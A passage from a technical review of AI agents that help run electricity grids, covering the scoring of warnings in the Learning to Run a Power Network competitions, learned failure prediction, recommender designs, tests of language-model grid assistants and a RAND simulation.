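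They judged both agents fairly reliable, but found that the agents were not selective enough about when and where they raised alarms and took up too much of the operator's attention. They concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

### Why a better agent is harder to warn about

Marot and colleagues then tested whether simple rules could produce good alarms. They applied the same rules to an agent that did nothing and an expert agent that used many simulations to choose its actions. Each agent ran 24 month-long scenarios and failed in all of them, so each had 24 failures to warn of.

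The simpler rule raised an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded, and named the area of the overload. It gave a successful alarm in 14 of the 24 scenarios for the agent that did nothing, but in only 10 for the expert agent.

The extended rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent could attack. It raised an alarm if the predicted load on any line exceeded a threshold, unless there had been another alarm recently. Successes rose to 21 for the do-nothing agent and to 13 for the expert agent. The rule is close to the approach of the 2023 competition, in which agents gave separate alerts for individual lines and Grid2Op assessed them once per attack.

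The rules worked better for the worse agent, which did nothing, because its failures were easier to predict. If a line is out, another is overloaded and nobody intervenes, the grid will probably fail. The expert agent often cleared the overload, but the rule raised an alarm anyway. Suppose this situation arises 20 times and the do-nothing agent fails in 16 of them, so 16 of the 20 alarms are correct. If the expert agent prevents failure in 14 of those 16 cases, only two of the 20 alarms are correct. The unnecessary alarms also use up the alarm budget, so the agent may be unable to raise one when it does fail.

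The expert agent's remaining failures were also harder. It had dealt with the slow, visible problems, so a larger share of its failures were sudden collapses within minutes of an attack. Running longer may have added to the difficulty by giving the agent more time to use up its budget before it failed.

To predict the failure of a capable agent, an alarm must account for the agent's next actions as well as the condition of the grid. Marot and colleagues concluded that rules were not enough and proposed learning the alarm from data. Other researchers later adopted this approach.

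A warning rate is therefore misleading unless it is reported with the agent's operating performance. Under the extended rule, the agent that did nothing gave a successful alarm before 88 per cent of its failures, compared with 63 per cent for the competition winner. The figures come from different scenarios and are not strictly comparable, but no operator would prefer the agent that did nothing. The competition avoided this problem by giving the operating score most of the weight.

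### A formula in place of the operator

The competition tested whether an agent could recognise that it was close to failure and warn of it using a limited number of alarms. An assistant would need this ability. Marot and colleagues describe their paper as an investigation of whether operators can develop trust in agents, but no operators took part. Studies with operators would be needed to show whether such alarms lead people to trust an agent.

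The organisers chose the numbers that represented the operator. They set the ideal warning time at 35 minutes and noted that future competitions might adjust it. Grid2Op's default settings put it at 60 minutes and accept any alarm raised less than two hours before a failure. With that window, the top two agents would have had a valid alarm before all 16 of their failures instead of nine. The organisers' narrower window is probably more realistic, because an operator can do little in 10 minutes, but a result such as "five failures out of eight" still depends as much on the window as on the agent.

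The attention budget also leaves out much of what competes for an operator's attention. It recovers at the same rate on a quiet night and during a storm. Telephone calls from neighbouring control rooms and alarms from other applications have no effect on it. An operator who has just seen ten false alarms may ignore the next one, but the simulation counts every alarm in full if the budget allows it.

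The competition's largest omission was that nobody responded to the alarm. In a control room, the alarm would be meant to help an operator prevent the blackout. If the operator succeeded, the agent would still score 100 points under the formula for surviving the week, the same as if the alarm had been unnecessary. The competition could therefore reward an accurate prediction of failure but could not measure whether the prediction helped anyone.

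An alarm that names the wrong area loses a third of its score, but an operator who trusted it might spend the whole 35 minutes studying the wrong part of the grid and be worse off than if it had named no area. Eight of the nine valid alarms named the wrong area or more than one, so an experiment with operators might rank these agents quite differently.

The score also ignored what condition an agent left the grid in. An operator taking over from SupremaciaChina in the January week would have found a layout far from normal after the agent's long series of changes, and would have had to work out what those changes were before looking for a remedy. A test could give operators recorded cases like this at 15, 35 and 55 minutes before the failure and count how many blackouts they prevent, with and without being told the named area.

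## The 2023 competition: alerts for each vulnerable line, and learned failure prediction

In 2021, the opponent often cut a line and the grid failed minutes later, before an agent could give a useful warning. The 2023 competition moved the warning to before the cut. At each five-minute step, an agent could name the lines whose loss it did not expect to survive. Each such warning, called an alert, counted only if the opponent then cut the line.

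RTE and the Île-de-France region ran the competition as the Paris Region AI Challenge for Energy Transition. *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by the winning company, Artelys, describes the simulated grid, which had 118 substations, 186 lines, batteries and a generation mix modelled on France in 2035, with 30 per cent renewables. The simulator came with 832 week-long scenarios, almost 16 years of data. The organisers divided the grid into three zones, and an agent could act in all three at once. The agent could choose from about 75,000 changes to single substations, so choosing one in each zone allowed up to 16 trillion combinations.

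### What an alert covered

Each alert covered the hour after the loss of a line. Artelys explains that agents had to anticipate when they could not keep the grid running for as long as operators would need to respond. In the invented congestion case, no alert for line A at 14:00 would therefore mean that, if lightning struck the line then, the agent could probably keep the city supplied until 15:00, by which time an operator could have taken over.

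The alert had to be active when the line went out. Grid2Op's code compares each attack with the alerts that the agent sent in the same step, before the agent could see the attack. An alert sent at 14:00 did not count for a line lost at 14:30 unless the agent kept repeating it.

By default, Grid2Op rewards an agent as follows after the loss of a line:

| Outcome | Alert in force | No alert |
|---|---|---|
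| The grid survives the next hour | −1 | +1 |
| The grid fails within the hour | +2 | −10 |

The agent also earns 1 for finishing the week. Everything else earns 0, including a blackout with no attack in the hour before it. Unlike the 2021 alarms, alerts therefore do not cover failures that develop from rising demand alone.

If the opponent cuts several lines within the hour, the code averages the reward over them. Suppose the opponent cuts lines A and B, the grid fails, and the agent had given an alert only for A. The reward is −4, the average of 2 for A and −10 for B.

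### The one-in-seven threshold

Let p be the probability that the grid fails within an hour of losing a particular line. The expected rewards, if the opponent cuts that line, are:

with an alert: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

without an alert: −10p + (1 − p) = 1 − 11p

The alert is the better choice when 3p − 1 > 1 − 11p, which means p > 1/7, or about 14 per cent.

Suppose an agent estimates p as 0.3 for line A and 0.1 for line B. For A, the expected reward is −0.1 with an alert and −2.3 without one. For B, it is −0.7 with an alert and −0.1 without one, so the agent should give an alert for A only.

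The threshold is low because an agent loses 12 points for failing to predict a blackout, the difference between +2 and −10, but only 2 for an unnecessary alert. If F is the penalty for an unnecessary alert and M the penalty for a missed blackout, the threshold is F/(F + M), here 2/14, or 1/7. When p is exactly 1/7, six alerts in seven will prove unnecessary.

The chance of losing the line does not affect the threshold. An agent should give an alert for a line that fails once in 50 years if the grid would probably not survive its loss. The N-1 rule likewise covers every listed element, however reliable it is.

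The competition may have used a different threshold. The 2023 scoring code in Grid2Op (2023) calculates the assistant score with a separate component, _AlertTrustScore, instead of the default reward. It multiplies the result by 100 and limits the loss to −300. Multiplying every reward by the same number would leave the threshold at 1 in 7, but changing the penalty for one mistake relative to the other would move it. For example, a penalty of −20 for a missed blackout would lower it to 1 in 12. One in seven is therefore the correct threshold for an agent trained on the default reward, but only a rough guide to the threshold that scored best in the competition.

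An agent would learn slowly from this reward alone, because the result arrives an hour after the alert, and only if the opponent has cut a line. With one attack a day, an agent that survived the week would receive about eight non-zero rewards in 2,016 steps.

### How alerts decided first place

Each agent's total score was a weighted sum of its operating score (0.6), its assistant score (0.25) and a score for using renewable energy instead of curtailing it (0.15). Artelys published the top three teams' results, including its own, but did not name the other two teams.

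| Team | Total | Operation | Renewables | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

These figures come from the winner, but the weights in Grid2Op's code reproduce all three totals to within 0.01.

The assistant score decided first place. The runner-up did slightly better on operation and much better on renewables, which put it 2.2 points ahead in the total on those two parts. Artelys led by 12.16 points on the assistant score, which was worth 3.04 points in the total, so it won by 0.85. The runner-up would have won if the assistant score had counted for less than about 19 per cent of the total, with the other two weights in the same proportion.

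Artelys attributes its assistant score to the agent's ability to predict its own failures. Part of the score may instead reflect survival, since the default reward gives a point for every attack that an agent survives without an alert. Artelys notes that a perfect agent would never raise an alert. The top two teams had almost the same operating score, which suggests that survival does not explain the whole gap between their assistant scores. But the operating score also includes operating costs, so the two agents could have had different numbers of blackouts. The white paper does not give the counts of correct, missed and unnecessary alerts that would settle the question.

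Another agent's assistant score rose with the number of weeks it survived. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, an undated web article, compares three versions of the agent on 208 weeks of competition data. The versions differ in how they coordinate actions across the zones. One completed 135 weeks and had an assistant score of 35.07. The other two completed 149 and 150 weeks, with assistant scores of 42.94 and 44.61. The article describes no change to how the agent chose its alerts, so the higher scores may have come mainly from keeping the grid running.

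### How the winning agent worked

Artelys divided the work among several specialised programs, with another program coordinating them. The agent acts only when a line is overloaded or is forecast to be, and it looks for a topology action first.

The designers built the topology program in four stages:

1. They simulated many actions and kept those that worked most consistently.
2. A greedy agent chose the best action from this shorter list in a large number of grid states.
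3. A neural network learned to imitate those choices, so that it could propose an action without trying them all.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the network further, so that it could adapt to how a situation develops over several steps.

If no topology action is good enough, a second program calculates a combination of redispatch and curtailment that relieves the overload while limiting cost and carbon emissions. It tries the grid's current layout first and, if that fails, the best layouts proposed by the topology program. The agent simulates its actions before carrying them out.

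A third program returns the grid to its original layout when conditions are calm, and can do this in one zone while another needs a remedy. This would help an operator who had to take over, because the grid would be closer to a layout they know. The competition did not score agents on this.

The white paper does not explain how the agent chose its alerts. Grid2Op (2023) shows one way to choose them with a simple example agent. For each line that can have an alert, the example agent simulates losing the line one step ahead, then counts the overloads and records the highest load. It ranks the lines by these results and gives alerts for the worst 30 per cent, if the highest load is at least 99 per cent of a line's limit. If 20 lines can have alerts, it would give at most six at a time.

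Like the alarm rules that Marot and colleagues tested, this method does not account for whether the agent could repair the damage. In the congestion case, it would give an alert for line A because losing A pushes B to 117 per cent, even though an agent that knew the substation split would not need one. The 30 per cent limit is also arbitrary, because the sixth-worst line may need no alert on a calm day and the seventh-worst may be dangerous in a storm.

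In another part of the competition, the organisers tested agents on a more realistic simulator than the one used for training. Artelys's score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after some retraining. These scores excluded the assistant part, so they do not show whether the alerts stayed accurate. A small error in the predicted flows could push a line just over the alert threshold without changing the agent's choice of action.

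### Delft and later competitions

Delft University of Technology organised a second competition with RTE in 2023. Its presentation slides, TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), describe the aim as an assistant that gives operators trusted recommendations, but the agents acted alone, as in 2020, and the competition did not test warnings. CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023) lists 7 September as the start of the final test, in which each team's last successful entry ran once on private data.

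Twelve teams made 410 submissions. The winner, BYZ-UCSC, scored 58.98, ahead of ACT SMART with 54.44 and HybridAgent with 42.44. HybridAgent's two members, Anandsingh Chauhan and Mayank Baranwal, had also worked on PowRL. The organisers reused the 118-substation grid from a 2022 competition. According to the *Reward* page of the Grid2Op simulator's documentation, only the Paris Region grid supports alerts.

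There is no sign that a later edition tested them either. Grid2Op's documentation page *Utility classes* lists scoring code for competitions from 2020 to 2023 and none after that. IRT SystemX's *PowerGrid Dataset* describes a different competition that used the Paris Region grid, but that competition aimed to make grid simulations faster.

### Learning to predict failure from data

After the 2021 competition, Marot and colleagues suggested learning to predict failures from data instead of writing rules. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* for three agents on the 2022 grid that Delft also used. The first agent did nothing. The second changed substation layouts when a line reached 95 per cent of its limit. The third also looked for a better overall layout once a line passed 85 per cent.

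Each agent ran 1,662 week-long scenarios ten times, with different random events each time. The agent that did nothing failed in 99 per cent of its runs. The other two failed in about 70 per cent, so there were many failures of active agents to learn from. The three agents failed 39,635 times in total.

Lehna and colleagues first sorted the failures into five groups by the condition of the grid one step before the end. Two groups made up most of the data:

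| Average one step before failure | Changed layout | Disconnected lines |
|---|---|---|
| Substations changed | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Lines out of service | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Load on the most heavily loaded line | 103% | 143% |
| Share of the passive agent's failures | 10% | 56% |
| Share of the two active agents' failures | 61% and 58% | 12% and 12% |

These figures support the earlier finding that a better agent's failures are harder to predict. When the passive agent failed, several lines were often out and another was badly overloaded. The active agents usually failed with most lines in service and the most heavily loaded line barely over its limit. A simple alarm rule would barely distinguish such a state from many others that the agent survives.

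The researchers then trained five kinds of model to recognise a coming failure. They used 189,563 snapshots of the grid. Half came from heavily loaded moments at least six steps before any failure, which counted as survival. The rest were split equally between 25, 15 and 5 minutes before a failure. Each model had to classify snapshots into these four categories. The researchers put all snapshots from the same scenario in either the training or the test data, so that a model could not succeed by memorising a particular week.

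LightGBM, a method that builds many small decision trees to correct one another's errors, gave the best results. It chose the right answer out of four in 82 per cent of cases, while always answering "survival" would have been right in 50 per cent. It correctly distinguished survival from failure in 87 per cent of cases, and in the same percentage of 6,036 snapshots from the competition's validation scenarios, which RTE provided.

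The model's predictions were least certain when a warning would have been most useful. Five minutes before a failure, it assigned an average probability of 81 per cent to the correct answer. Twenty-five minutes before, it assigned an average of 38 per cent to survival. Lehna and colleagues explain that a sudden attack can bring down a grid that looked safe shortly before. They consider 25 minutes enough time to alert an operator. Under the 2021 scoring rule, an alarm that named the right area would have earned 84 points at 25 minutes, 36 at 15 minutes and none at 5 minutes.

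In this study, snapshots from 30 minutes or more before a failure counted as survival. A warning 35 minutes before a failure, which the 2021 organisers thought ideal, would therefore have counted as an error.

The 87 per cent figure would also mean something different in a control room, where failures are much rarer than in the study's data. Suppose the model correctly predicts 87 per cent of failures and 87 per cent of survivals, and that 10 of every 1,000 heavily loaded moments lead to a failure. It would warn of about nine of the ten failures but also give about 129 false warnings, so only about one warning in 16 would be correct. The operator could reduce false warnings by requiring a higher probability before the system gives a warning, but it would then miss more failures.

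The model relied mainly on how long particular lines had been overloaded. It also used the time of day and which of the three agents was running. The agent matters because a grid state that is dangerous under one agent may be harmless under another, so a predictor may need new training data whenever the agent changes.

Some failures did not depend on the agent. Losing one particular line on this grid always caused a blackout in less than 15 minutes, and attacks on that line accounted for 4,057 failures, about a tenth of the total. Under the 2021 rules, any alarm raised after the attack would have come too late to be valid. An alert for that line would always have been correct, but an operator would need to see it only once. It would be better to fix the grid or let the agent disconnect some customers.

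Lehna and colleagues' model predicts whether the grid will fail, but does not identify the line whose loss would cause the failure. To extend the approach to alerts, researchers could copy a state of the grid, cut one line, let the agent run for an hour and record whether the grid survived. Repeating this for 20 lines would take 240 simulated steps per state, plus the agent's own search for actions. That may be too slow during operation, but a model trained on many recorded results could give an estimate immediately. Unlike the example agent's rule, this estimate would reflect the agent's actions after the loss.

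Those estimates would need to be calibrated before the 1-in-7 threshold could be applied to them. Of the cases with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, for example, about one in five should end in a blackout. Lehna and colleagues measured accuracy, which does not guarantee calibration. They also suggest that the agent itself could use such predictions, acting when the risk of failure is high instead of waiting for a line to reach a fixed load.

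### Alarms and alerts in a control room

The two competitions asked for different information and penalised different mistakes.

| | Alarm (2021) | Alert (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What it names | one of three areas | the line whose loss is dangerous |
| What it covers | any coming failure | a failure within an hour of losing that line |
| When it counts | 15 to 55 minutes before the failure | if in force when the line goes out |
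| Cost of a false warning | attention budget | points, but only if the line goes out |

In the congestion case, the alarm at 15:40 left the operator 20 minutes to find a remedy for an overload that had already begun. An alert for line A could have come at 14:00, while both lines were still working. The operator could then have simulated the loss of A, seen the overload on B and prepared the substation split or ordered redispatch. Alerts also fit existing practice, because operators study the loss of individual lines under the N-1 rule.

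However, the 2023 score gave agents no reason to warn early. An alert that first appeared less than five minutes before the loss of a line earned as much as one that had been in force all afternoon. The 2021 score had depended heavily on timing. Operators would need a rule that rewards earlier warnings, especially if the remedy is a power station that takes hours to start.

False alerts are also harder to count than false alarms. If an agent gives alerts for ten lines and the opponent cuts one, the score doesn't reflect the other nine. The agent cannot predict which line the opponent will cut, so it still has a reason to avoid unnecessary alerts. But the score does not measure how many alerts an operator would have to read, or how often the list changes. A stable list of six lines may be easy to work with, while one that changes every five minutes could be as distracting as a series of alarms.

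The right threshold for an operator depends on what they can do about the warning. If preparation would prevent the blackout, it is worth its cost C when:

q × p × L > C

Here q is the chance of losing the line, p is the chance that a blackout follows, and L is the cost of the blackout. Suppose q is 1 in 1,000 for the next hour, L is €50 million and an hour of redispatch costs €10,000. Redispatch is worth paying for if p is 0.5, because the expected loss is €25,000, but not if p is 1/7, because the expected loss is then only about €7,100.

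Under the N-1 rule, an operator cannot make this choice by expected loss alone. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the grid would fail after losing a listed line, an agent earns a higher expected reward under the default settings by giving no alert, but the operator still has to find a remedy.

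## Recommending agents tested in simulation

An alert identifies a line whose loss the grid could not withstand, but the operator still has to find a remedy. The Vienna company enliteAI built a recommender from the agent that won the 2022 Learning to Run a Power Network competition, and showed how it might fit into a system operator's existing routines. All the published results come from simulations without human operators.

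### The agent that won in 2022

The competition described in *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) had no role for an operator either. The 118-substation grid had a generation mix imagined for 2050, with less than 3 per cent of electricity from fossil fuels. An agent could switch lines, split substations, redispatch, curtail and use seven batteries. Its score combined the costs of energy losses, its own actions and any blackout. In the organisers' sample code, the agent's output is named "suggestion", and the next line carries it out.

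*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (Dorfer, Fuxjäger and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning agent. The agent considers only 2,000 of the 72,958 topology actions, the ones that a brute-force search picked most often. A neural network gives each of these a probability. In training, the agent used the same kind of search as the later agent of Zetto and colleagues, and the network learned to give higher probabilities to the actions that this search chose.

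The trained network can also work without the search. Dorfer and colleagues compared several ways of using it on 52 weeks of data, with ten sets of random line losses for each week.

| How the agent chooses | Steps survived | Redispatch and curtailment per step |
|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 19.2% | 0 |
| takes the network's first choice | 50.4% | 0 |
| simulates all 2,000 actions and takes the best | 61.1% | 0 |
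| simulates the network's top 25 and takes the best | 65.3% | 0 |
| uses redispatch and curtailment only | 74.5% | 989 MW |
| combines the network's top 5 with redispatch and curtailment | 82.1% | 396 MW |

The combined agent survived longest and used 60 per cent less redispatch and curtailment than the agent that used only those measures. This reduction is measured in megawatts, so the money saved would depend on which power stations changed their output.

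The network's top-ranked action was often poor, and simulating its top 25 actions raised survival by 15 percentage points. When the agent also needed redispatch, the top-ranked topology action was the best one to combine with it in only 65 per cent of cases. A recommender that showed an operator only that action would have hidden a better option in about a third of these cases.

### Planning the next day

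In *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control*, Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues (2023) add the agent to the system operator's day-ahead planning. The agent steps through the forecast day, and whenever the grid becomes unsafe it chooses a topology action, redispatch or both. In calm periods it returns the substations to their normal layout and the generators to their planned output. This produces a schedule that an operator can study before the day begins.

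The operator sets a preference, α, between 0 and 1. At 0 the agent uses only redispatch, and at 1 it uses only topology actions. At low values in between, it chooses a topology action only if that is substantially better than redispatch. Fuxjäger and colleagues tested five values of α on the roughly 246 days of the year that had congestion, with the opponent turned off. The table gives congestion as a share of what remained when nobody acted, and the other two measures as shares of their highest values.

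| α | Remaining congestion | Switching operations | Redispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 2.82% | 95.71% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 56.59% | 20.38% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 84.61% | 3.35% |
| 1 | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

All three mixed settings left less congestion than either extreme, but the effect of α is uneven. Raising it from 0 to 0.25 saves about 4 per cent of the redispatch, and raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 saves another 75 per cent of the original amount. An operator could not guess this from the value of α, so it makes sense to compute plans at several values and compare them, as Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest.

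In an example from one difficult summer day, the most heavily loaded line is due to pass its limit at 8 a.m. With α at 0.5, the agent changes the topology at that point and adds a moderate amount of redispatch at about 9.30, when the load would otherwise have approached 120 per cent. This plan needs about 60 per cent less redispatch than the redispatch-only plan and about 80 per cent fewer switching operations than the topology-only plan.

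These results assume that the forecast is right and no line fails. Fuxjäger and colleagues also tested topology-only plans against four wrong wind forecasts. In two, all wind output was 10 per cent higher or lower than expected. In the others, it was 25 per cent higher in one half of the grid and 25 per cent lower in the other. More than 75 per cent of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with "potentially disastrous overflows". An operator choosing between plans would need to know which actions those are.

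The company expects smaller savings on a real grid, partly because operators may prefer some redispatch to a long series of switching operations that each achieve little.

### From a policy to a list of proposals

The second enliteAI design gives advice in real time. A program monitors the grid, and when a line is likely to exceed its limit, the agent searches for actions that would bring the grid back to a safe state. In under three seconds, the operator sees a ranked list of actions. The operator can simulate any of them and check whether the grid would still meet the N-1 rule afterwards. Once the operator confirms an action, the program applies it and resumes monitoring.

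The agent behind this list learned to act alone, but an operator needs more from it than a good action. First, the options have to differ in ways that matter. The five highest-ranked actions could all be layouts of the same substation, and if a maintenance crew is working there, the operator can't use any of them. Varying α is a simple way to get a wider range of options. For the overload on line B, it might produce the substation split alone, 200 megawatts of redispatch alone, and a different split with less redispatch.

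Each option also needs a forecast covering the time it will be in force. The split leaves line B only just under its limit, so if the wind is still rising, the line could be overloaded again within the hour. The wind test suggests also showing the result under a wrong forecast. Fuxjäger and colleagues were considering a module to do this.

Explaining the agent's recommendations is harder. The network produces probabilities, and a probability of 0.4 for the split doesn't explain the recommendation. enliteAI's interface instead shows the simulated consequences of each option, so an operator can see what the split would achieve, but not why the agent ranked it above the others.

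The advice must also remain useful when the operator declines part of it. An agent acting alone always completes its own sequences, so it does not learn from states in which a plan was left unfinished. Suppose one three-step plan takes line B to 96, then 104, then 85 per cent of its limit, while another takes it to 95, 93 and 91. The first ends with a lower load, but an operator who stops after two steps leaves the line overloaded. If operators accept each step with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, they will complete only 51 per cent of three-step plans (0.8³). A recommender should therefore check every intermediate state as well as the last one.

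In enliteAI's design, the agent searches again when the state of the grid changes. But refusing a proposal leaves the grid almost unchanged, so a new search may well produce the same one. *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space* (2024) outlines a possible remedy for another grid agent, which it lists as work in progress. Operators would mark bad recommendations and apply their own solutions, and the agent would learn from both. But if an operator rejects a split because a crew is at the substation that day, the agent may learn to avoid that split even when it would be a good action, so the interface would need to prompt operators for their reasons.

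### Past cases as reasons

A recommender can store past cases and reuse them, much as operators do. Amdouni, Khouadjia and colleagues (2023), from the research institute IRT SystemX and RTE, designed *Grid2Onto* for this purpose. It is an ontology, a formal vocabulary that lets software store facts and draw conclusions from them. Its 121 classes cover the grid's equipment, observations, problems, actions and performance measures. Under one definition, any problem on a line loaded above its limit is classified as an overload.

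When the simulator reports an overload, the system stores it with the state of the grid and the action taken. Later, the operator can ask for actions associated with similar overloads, ranked by a chosen performance measure, and look up the earlier situations. Amdouni and colleagues hope these precedents will help operators trust the advice. In the congestion case, the operator might find that the same split had relieved line B on four windy afternoons, and could check those records.

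The usefulness of past cases depends on what counts as similar. The paper's sample query returns every stored overload with its line, load and past action, without comparing them with the present case. A split that worked with all the weaker routes in service could be dangerous with one of them out. Relying on the store may also reinforce old habits, because it can return only actions that a person or agent has already tried.

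Amdouni and colleagues demonstrated the system on a scripted incident in Grid2Op. An alarm appeared, the display showed the overloaded line in red, and the system listed its recommendations. Experts on the project approved the results. The demonstration did not measure how often the retrieved actions would have worked, or whether operators would have found better ones on their own.

### Language models for grid studies

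Since 2025, researchers have also tested language models as assistants that take requests in plain language. In these designs, the language model selects the calculations, a conventional solver computes the power flows, and the language model explains the results.

In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026), two researchers at RTE, describe an assistant that uses several AI agents to run grid studies. When an engineer asks what would happen if a certain line went out of service, a planning agent divides the request into steps and shows them to the engineer for approval. Other agents then load the grid, define the outage, run the analysis and collect the violated limits. Each calls pypowsybl, a simulation package that RTE uses, through a standard interface between language models and software. The assistant summarises the findings,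 and the engineer approves any new round of work.

The server keeps track of the grid and its changes from one call to the next. It also filters the results, because a full N-1 analysis can produce more than a language model can process at once. Engineers can look up the unfiltered results and export the study as a program they can rerun. Picault and Goubet also want the available tools to depend on the user's job, so that someone in grid operation could not alter the structure of the network model.

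In preliminary tests, the system completed a multi-step N-1 analysis on standard test grids and on grids the size of RTE's. Picault and Goubet report no error rate, but they plan to measure one and to study how RTE engineers use the system.

Other tests show how an assistant can go wrong even when the solver calculates correctly. *GridMind* (2025) asked language models to find the five most critical lines on a 118-bus grid. GPT-5 took 92.7 seconds and reported a worst overload of 137 per cent. The smaller GPT-5 Mini took 24.8 seconds, listed one different line and reported 165 per cent. The paper had no reference answer and suggests that the smaller model may have found something the others missed. Conventional software could determine which answer was correct by simulating each outage separately on a grid of this size.

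Mylonas, Foti and colleagues (2026) designed *PowerAgentBench-SS* to catch such errors. An agent draws what they call a false-safe conclusion when it treats a dangerous case as safe without a supporting calculation. In their pilot test, an agent must find the most dangerous of 1,035 double outages on a 39-bus grid. It may simulate only 80 and report 20. The scoring separates dangerous cases that the agent reported, those it both simulated and reported, and those it simulated but did not report.

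The false-safe rate is the share of dangerous cases that are not among those the agent simulated and reported. The pilot counts 52 cases as dangerous but lets the agent report only 20, so even a perfect agent would miss 32, a rate of 62 per cent. The rate can therefore be used to rank agents, but not to estimate how often an operator would be falsely reassured.

Success also varies between models and from one attempt to the next. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) gave six models ten attempts each at a study of grid stability after faults. To succeed, a model had to complete the procedure, simulate the critical cases, identify the unstable one and consider only permitted remedies. Two models succeeded all ten times, two succeeded nine times, one succeeded seven times and one never succeeded. Ten successes out of ten are encouraging, but a model that fails one attempt in five on average would still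 get that result about 11 per cent of the time.

Agents can misjudge which problem is more serious. *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026) reports that four language-model agents did well on three planning tasks. But they needed more engineering guidance to recognise that an outage for which the optimiser finds no feasible solution is more serious than one that only raises costs. An engineer would know that the lack of a feasible solution can mean a blackout. A summary that describes both outages correctly but lists the expensive one first could lead an operator to deal with the less serious one first.

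Dividing the work among several agents does not necessarily help. *RestoreBench* (2026) asked models to correct 46 grid cases in which the power-flow calculation had failed to find a solution. Agents with tools generally did better than a plain chatbot, but using several agents instead of one cost much more and did not consistently improve the results. The task differs from RTE's, but this result is a reason to compare RTE's design with a single agent.

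### Offline studies and real-time advice

These language-model tests concern studies that engineers can check before anyone acts on the grid, whereas advice during an overload has to arrive within minutes and be safe to carry out. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial, describes GridDebugAgent, which comes closer to providing such advice. It proposes a repair, runs the power flow and tries again if any limit is still violated, for up to 50 rounds. In one example, it lowers generator voltage settings after a line outage and confirms that no violations remain. This check can only confirm that the repair works in the model, which may not match the real grid.

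In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a language model only to help train a reinforcement learning agent, by suggesting better actions and reassessing rewards. The trained agent then controls the grid without it because, they say, language models are too slow for control loops that need a response in under a second.

A recommender for human operators has more time than that, but an assistant that took 92.7 seconds, as GPT-5 did, would use up much of the few minutes available in the congestion case. *GridMind* also returned only a list of critical lines, so operators would still have to find a remedy. It would be reasonable to have an agent like enliteAI's propose remedies within seconds and to use a language model for the studies done hours or days earlier.

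### RAND's simulation of many AI users

All these tests involve one assistant. RAND, an American research institute, simulated what might happen as AI spread among many companies on a grid. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) report the results in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper without formal peer review. Its "operators" are companies that generate power or buy it for groups of consumers, not control-room staff.

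In the game, each company tries to increase its own payoff, and all of them lose if generation and consumption do not match. One randomly chosen company at a time may change its output or demand. It picks action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where u is the payoff, T controls how strongly the company favours the best option, and the sum covers every option open to it. Bad choices are unlikely but possible.

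Tapia and colleagues represented AI by changing these rules in four separate ways. In the first, companies with AI could consider every possible action, while the others considered only actions close to their current one. In the other three, companies with AI got more turns, lost their network connection less often, or favoured the best option more strongly. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns for each setting.

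Problems arose only with the wider choice of actions. With a few AI users, total welfare rose towards its maximum, near 0 on the game's scale. With more of them, a growing number of runs fell to a stable but much worse level of about −4.5 million. The paper is inconsistent about whether six AI users of each type were already too many. Companies without AI could make only small mistakes, but a company with every option open occasionally made a very bad choice, and the companies that moved next could not always compensate.

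Restricting the AI users to small changes prevented the fall. But even in this model, limiting an AI system's actions had a drawback, because total welfare settled at about −970,000, well below the roughly −15,000 reached with few AI users and no restriction.

The study models "AI" as a longer list of options combined with some randomness, so the companies without it simply have fewer actions available. The model has no overloaded lines or cascades. It also contains nothing like the struggle described in RAND's popular account of the study, in which "grid operators" without AI try to make sense of the others' unexpected moves. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model on which they built theirs, and they warn that the results may apply only to their own model.

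The result is weak evidence about recommenders in control rooms, where an operator would simulate a drastic action before taking it. But it does suggest testing several agents together instead of only one. Researchers could divide a simulated grid between several control rooms, give each its own recommender, and see whether actions that look safe on their own cause an overload when two rooms take them at once.

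### Acceptance, delay and misuse

enliteAI's survival figure of 82.1 per cent assumes that somebody carries out every proposal within the same five-minute step. An operator who needs eight minutes to check a proposal would act at least one step later, on a grid that has changed in the meantime. Researchers could measure the effect of this without recruiting anyone, by making the simulator hold back each action for one, two or three steps.

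They could also simulate random refusals, but real operators would refuse selectively. Survival could exceed 82.1 per cent if operators rejected mostly bad proposals. If they rejected unfamiliar ones, they might lose the unusual substation layouts that produce most of the savings. Operators who refused every topology action would have only redispatch and curtailment, which in the same tests achieved 74.5 per cent survival at about two and a half times the volume.

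Misuse is harder to simulate. An operator might carry out the switching that a day-ahead plan scheduled for 8 a.m. even though the wind has moved to the other half of the grid, or accept the first option on every list without simulating it. *PowerAgentBench-SS* has a mode in which a person must approve certain actions, but its log records only each approval, not how long the person spent checking the action.

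## The European project AI4REALNET: designs and test plans

AI4REALNET is a European research project that designs AI agents for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, and ways for operators to question, correct or overrule them. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of just under €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, an early 2026 presentation by its coordinator, Ricardo Bessa. RTE, TenneT and enliteAI are partners, so some of the competitions' organisers and winners also work on this project.

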